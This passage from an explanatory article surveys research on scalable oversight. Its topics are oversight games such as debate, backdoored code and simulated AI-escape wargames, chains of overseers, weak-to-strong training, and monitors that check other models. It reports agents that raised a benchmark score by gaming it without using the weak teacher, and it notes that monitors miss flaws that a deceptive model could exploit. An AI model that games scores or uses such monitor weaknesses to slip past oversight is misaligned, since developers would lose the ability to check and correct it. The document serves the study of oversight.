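where ReLU again replaces negative numbers with zero. Below *g*₁, the model is too weak to play properly and its rating stays at *E*₁. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points in the game. Above *g*₂ the model plays as well as anyone can, so the curve is flat again.

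A simple counting game shows all three stages. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can bring the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16 always wins, and once a model has found this strategy, more ability doesn't help. Engels and colleagues asked models to write programs that play the game, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the curve, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

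The slope α determines how much a gap in general ability matters. If α is 0.5 for both roles and they are otherwise evenly matched, a 400-point gap in general ability becomes a 200-point gap in the game. The overseer then wins 24% of the time instead of 9%. If the curve for the overseen model is flat, a stronger model is no harder to oversee than a weaker one.

### Four games at a gap of 400 points

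The main experiments used 14 models and four games. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen model's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of general ability on the overseer | Effect on the overseen model | Success at 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | Improves | Almost none | 51.7% |
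| Mafia | As villagers, find the one hidden opponent | Improves, more steeply | Improves | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | Improves slightly | Improves steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Improves | Almost none | 9.4% |

Debate has a far higher success rate than the other games largely because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. At this gap, the judge is estimated to do less than two percentage points better than guessing. In the other games, an overseer that played at random would almost never win, so even a 10% success rate reflects some skill.

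All four figures are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The researchers extended straight lines beyond that range and assumed that neither side's skill would plateau. They also allowed the overseer to work through a chain of intermediate models where that helped.

The steep slope for backdoor code mostly reflects programming skill, which makes the result less alarming than it looks. Stronger models succeeded more often mainly because they wrote more backdoors that worked. A working backdoor from a strong model was no more likely to get past the overseer than one from a weak model. Even the strongest models tested won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers.

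In the wargames, a third model decided what happened and whether the AI escaped. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that models playing a role in a story may behave differently from models that could really escape. They told the models to misbehave, but a model that had learned to deceive during training might be better at deceiving.

### Chains of overseers

If a weak model can't oversee a much stronger one directly, it might oversee a slightly stronger one, which developers would then trust to oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

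Suppose a gap of Δ points is divided into *n* equal steps and both slopes are 1. Let *A* be the overseer's advantage, meaning how many points higher a model is rated as an overseer than when another model oversees it. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

*P*(*n*) = [1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/*n* − *A*)/400))]^*n*.

With no advantage, a single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into four 100-point steps raises the success rate of each step to 36%, but all four succeed only 1.7% of the time. With an advantage of 600 points, the single step succeeds 76% of the time. Each of the four smaller steps succeeds about 95% of the time, and all four succeed 80% of the time.

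| Steps | Points per step | Success with no advantage | Success with a 600-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 76% |
| 2 | 200 | 5.8% | 83% |
| 4 | 100 | 1.7% | 80% |
| 10 | 40 | 0.03% | 68% |

Dividing the gap into more steps makes each step easier but adds opportunities to fail. For a 400-point gap, two steps are better than one only if the overseer's advantage is more than about 174 points. If the gap is less than about 241 points, one step is better than two, however large the advantage. For very large advantages, the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, where Δ is the gap in points. This is 2.3 for a gap of 400 points and 8.6 for one of 1,500.

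A chain therefore helps when the task already favours the overseer and the total gap is large, but not when the task favours the model being overseen. The slopes also matter, because later steps become easier when overseers improve faster than the models they oversee. So in the fitted results for Mafia, debate and wargames, the best number of steps grows with the gap. For backdoor code, two steps are best over a limited range of gaps, and a single step is better beyond that.

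The formula treats the steps as independent, but the experiments tested only single steps. If the same conditions make all the steps succeed or fail together, multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance that the whole chain succeeds. If a small error at one step makes the next overseer worse, multiplying them overestimates that chance. More basically, winning a game doesn't make the losing model trustworthy. Villagers who find the hidden player have learned which player to distrust. A chain of overseers also needs a further step, such as retraining, that turns the overseen model into a reliable overseer, and the calculation assumes that this step works.

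Developers would also have to repeat the process for later generations of models. If each repetition succeeds 80% of the time and any failure is permanent, the chance that developers are still in control falls to about 51% after three repetitions. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring this decline as a half-life, which here is about three repetitions. Even a chain with a fairly high success rate could be inadequate if developers have to rely on it often.

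### Weak judges of debates

The judges in these debates answered 20 questions from each of four datasets after reading three rounds of argument on each question. More capable judges chose the right answer more often on three of the datasets, but there was little trend on the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ. More capable debaters did not mislead judges more often. This is consistent with the hope that competition between the debaters protects the judge, but it doesn't show that debate helps a weak judge enough.

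Part of the gap was in knowledge, because judges couldn't see the article a question was based on, if there was one. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments suggest that this matters. When only the debaters had seen the source article, judges did better with debate than when answering alone, but results were mixed on tasks without this difference in information. A debater can quote a passage the judge hasn't seen more easily than it can give the judge the skill to follow a difficult argument.

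In Carro and colleagues' 2026 comparison, which hid no articles, debate helped human non-experts correct their judgements but did not help AI judges weaker than the debater correct theirs. This is more worrying for anyone who wants to use a small model as the judge, because results with human judges may not carry over.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

An overseer can also supply the labels that a stronger model learns from. Burns and colleagues studied this in 2023 under the name *weak-to-strong generalization*, and found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels sometimes does better than those labels. The standard measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

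PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*).

Here *W* is the weak teacher's score, *S* is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher's labels, and *C* is its score after learning from correct labels. Suppose a teacher classifies 60% of contract clauses correctly. If the strong model reaches 75% with the teacher's labels and would reach 90% with correct ones, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher.

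Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to raise the PGR when a Qwen model with half a billion weights taught a stronger Qwen model with 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a total of 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

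The agents could submit each idea to a server and get back its PGR, which takes correct labels to compute. A real overseer wouldn't have this help, because correct labels don't exist for work that nobody can check. The 0.97 therefore shows that some method used weak labels very well for these two models and these tasks, and that agents could find it when they had a reliable score to improve.

The methods generalised unevenly to other tasks and models. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. That trial tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so it does not rule out weak supervision for larger models.

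Some agents also found ways to raise the score without using the teacher. On mathematics tasks, for example, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Otherwise, a high PGR would have looked like successful weak supervision even though the weak model had contributed nothing.

The gap here was in both knowledge and skill, and the strong model only had to make good use of abilities it already had. Its teacher made honest mistakes, and the experiment did not test a strong model trying to exploit them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that similar agents had reduced ten alignment failures, including deception, and that their best method for reducing deception still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The agents' work was scored on benchmarks, so it did not test supervision by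 a weaker model.

### Checking another model's answer

A cheaper form of oversight is to have a second model read an answer and measure how surprising it finds the words. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested this in March 2026 with seven models of up to 8 billion weights. The checker writes nothing. In a single pass, it gives a probability *p*ᵢ to each of the answer's *T* tokens, and its surprise is

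1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T)^(1/*T*).

If the checker gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the surprise is 10, and if it gives both 0.5, the surprise is 2. The same pass also provides a second measure, the checker's uncertainty, which is high when the checker spreads probability across many tokens at each position.

Each method's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the checker's surprise scored 0.73 on average, while the answering model's own uncertainty scored 0.60. A second model helps here because it can detect errors that the first model makes with confidence.

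Gorbett and Jana also compared other ways of using the checker, in pairs where the checker was at least five percentage points more accurate than the model it checked.

| Test | Asking the checker whether the answer is right | Checker's surprise | Checker's uncertainty | Comparing with the checker's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA, with a source text | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
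| TriviaQA, without a source text | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

On MMLU, a checker could do almost as well by reading the answer as by solving the question. On GSM8K, solving the problem again worked much better than reading the answer, because an answer can contain an error in reasoning without containing any surprising words. This limits a weak overseer, which can't use this method on problems it can't solve.

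The effect of the capability gap also depended on the task. On MMLU, the size of the gap made no detectable difference (correlation 0.12), and models of similar size from different families made some of the best pairs, probably because they had learned to make different mistakes. On TriviaQA, which asks for facts, checkers with a larger advantage did better (correlation 0.63), which suggests that the checker needs knowledge the first model lacks. There was no clear trend on GSM8K.

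These results concern checkers that were at least as accurate as the models they checked, so they do not directly measure oversight by a weaker model. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, their accuracies differed by only one percentage point, yet the checker's surprise scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. A checker that shares the other model's gaps in knowledge may be confident about the same wrong answers.

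### Monitors without the right evidence

Some monitors fail because they lack information or instructions, and a stronger model would have the same problem. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine models as monitors on short exchanges in which an assistant gives a user a personal detail, such as a delivery address. The monitor has to decide whether the detail belongs to that user or has leaked from another user's account.

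If the two users' addresses look equally plausible, no monitor can tell them apart from this exchange. Xu makes this exact with the *total variation distance*, TV, which measures how different the exchanges with and without leaks are. It runs from 0, when they have the same probability distribution, to 1, when they never overlap. If monitors get equal credit for catching leaks and for approving clean exchanges, their accuracy is at most

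1/2 + TV/2.

At TV = 0, even a model with unlimited computing power can only guess, and all nine monitors scored about 50%. At TV = 1, the leaked detail was obviously the wrong kind of information, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked for this scored 100%, but the nine monitors averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%.

The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the more capable ones did not reliably miss less. The correlation with capability was 0.15, but nine models are too few to detect anything except a large effect. None of these models is close to the strongest of late 2026, so a newer model might notice the mismatch without help.

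Much of the shortfall came from the instructions. When Xu added a sentence asking whether the detail was of the right kind, the average for the seven models in this comparison rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. The same sentence made no difference at TV = 0, because the models had no evidence to use there.

A second experiment looked at what monitors need when one exchange is not enough. The overseer changed the other user's data and reran the same request. If the assistant's answer changed, it must have depended on data the assistant should not have used.

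| What the monitor had | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The exchange and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The exchange and the correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the monitor had to imagine the second run, and its imagined result matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Monitors that had the evidence but no rule often failed to use that evidence. Six models were right every time when they had both the evidence and the rule.

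The second run is a form of access, like the ability to rewind a model, and it can matter more than matching the model's time or knowledge, but the benefit varies with the task. Xu also tested whether monitors could detect an assistant that agrees with whatever the user says. Given a second run in which the user took the opposite view, and a rule for comparing the two runs, the monitors averaged 83.9% accuracy. Individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o mini, which had scored in the high nineties on leaks, was at chance, so a developer would have to test a monitor on each kind of misbehaviour separately.

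Two frontier models also missed a flaw in the study itself. They had approved an earlier version of the benchmark and agreed that a single exchange gave nothing away in any of its 40 categories. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable cases, a pattern that a monitor could have exploited without understanding the exchange. Correcting the flaw overturned three of the study's original findings.

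### Judging safety research

An overseer of AI researchers would have to judge work that no simple statistical test can check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models choose between two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them. Each researcher first worked alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores.

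People also found this hard. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Afterwards, judgements made with strong confidence agreed 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on these 92 pairs 77% of the time. A more common comparison gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

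Models scored between about 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but only narrowly above chance, and every other model was within two standard deviations of chance. More reasoning raised Claude Fable 5's score from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest, but the other models that Baig and colleagues tested at several settings did not improve consistently. With only 92 pairs, each model's margin of error is roughly ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

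Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. General ability evidently does not ensure that a model will agree with researchers' preferences.

Some of the models' errors came from misreading the task. They were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but they often did. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 got 69% right on the other 74 pairs. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setting, it was right on only about a quarter of those 18 pairs. Such a low score suggests that it consistently applied the wrong criterion, more than that it lacked knowledge. Swapping the order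 of the two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, not the ability to predict which research would succeed. A reader of the online version objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Before the discussions, the experts had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or about six minutes per proposal. With more time, they might change their preferences, and some of the models' apparent errors might prove correct.

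Models do better when a proposal contains a definite mistake. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiments from published machine learning papers and made a second version of each with a small change that introduced a flaw in the method. Models were shown each pair in both orders and had to identify the sounder version both times. Claude Opus 5, which was near chance on TASTE, scored 77.9% on these 1,858 pairs. The researchers estimate that about 86% of the pairs are valid, so some of the remaining errors may be due to invalid pairs. Models still tended to prefer flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional, and a model trying to get a bad experiment approved could exploit this.

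The difference in scores fits the distinction between checking and judging, since finding a flaw in a method is closer to checking, while deciding which of two sound projects is more valuable takes judgement. But the two tests also ask different questions and define a right answer differently, so we can't attribute the difference in scores to this distinction alone.

Carrying out research gives a model feedback that reading a proposal does not. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended machine learning tasks. The model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same performance (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). On this measure, frontier models had improved about twofold every three months since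 December 2025, although their final scores showed no such acceleration.

A model can therefore be better than experts at running a series of experiments while other models remain poor at choosing between proposals. In *TasteVal*, when a bad idea produced a bad result, the model could try something else within its budget. An overseer that has to approve a proposal before anyone runs the experiment has no result to correct its judgment.
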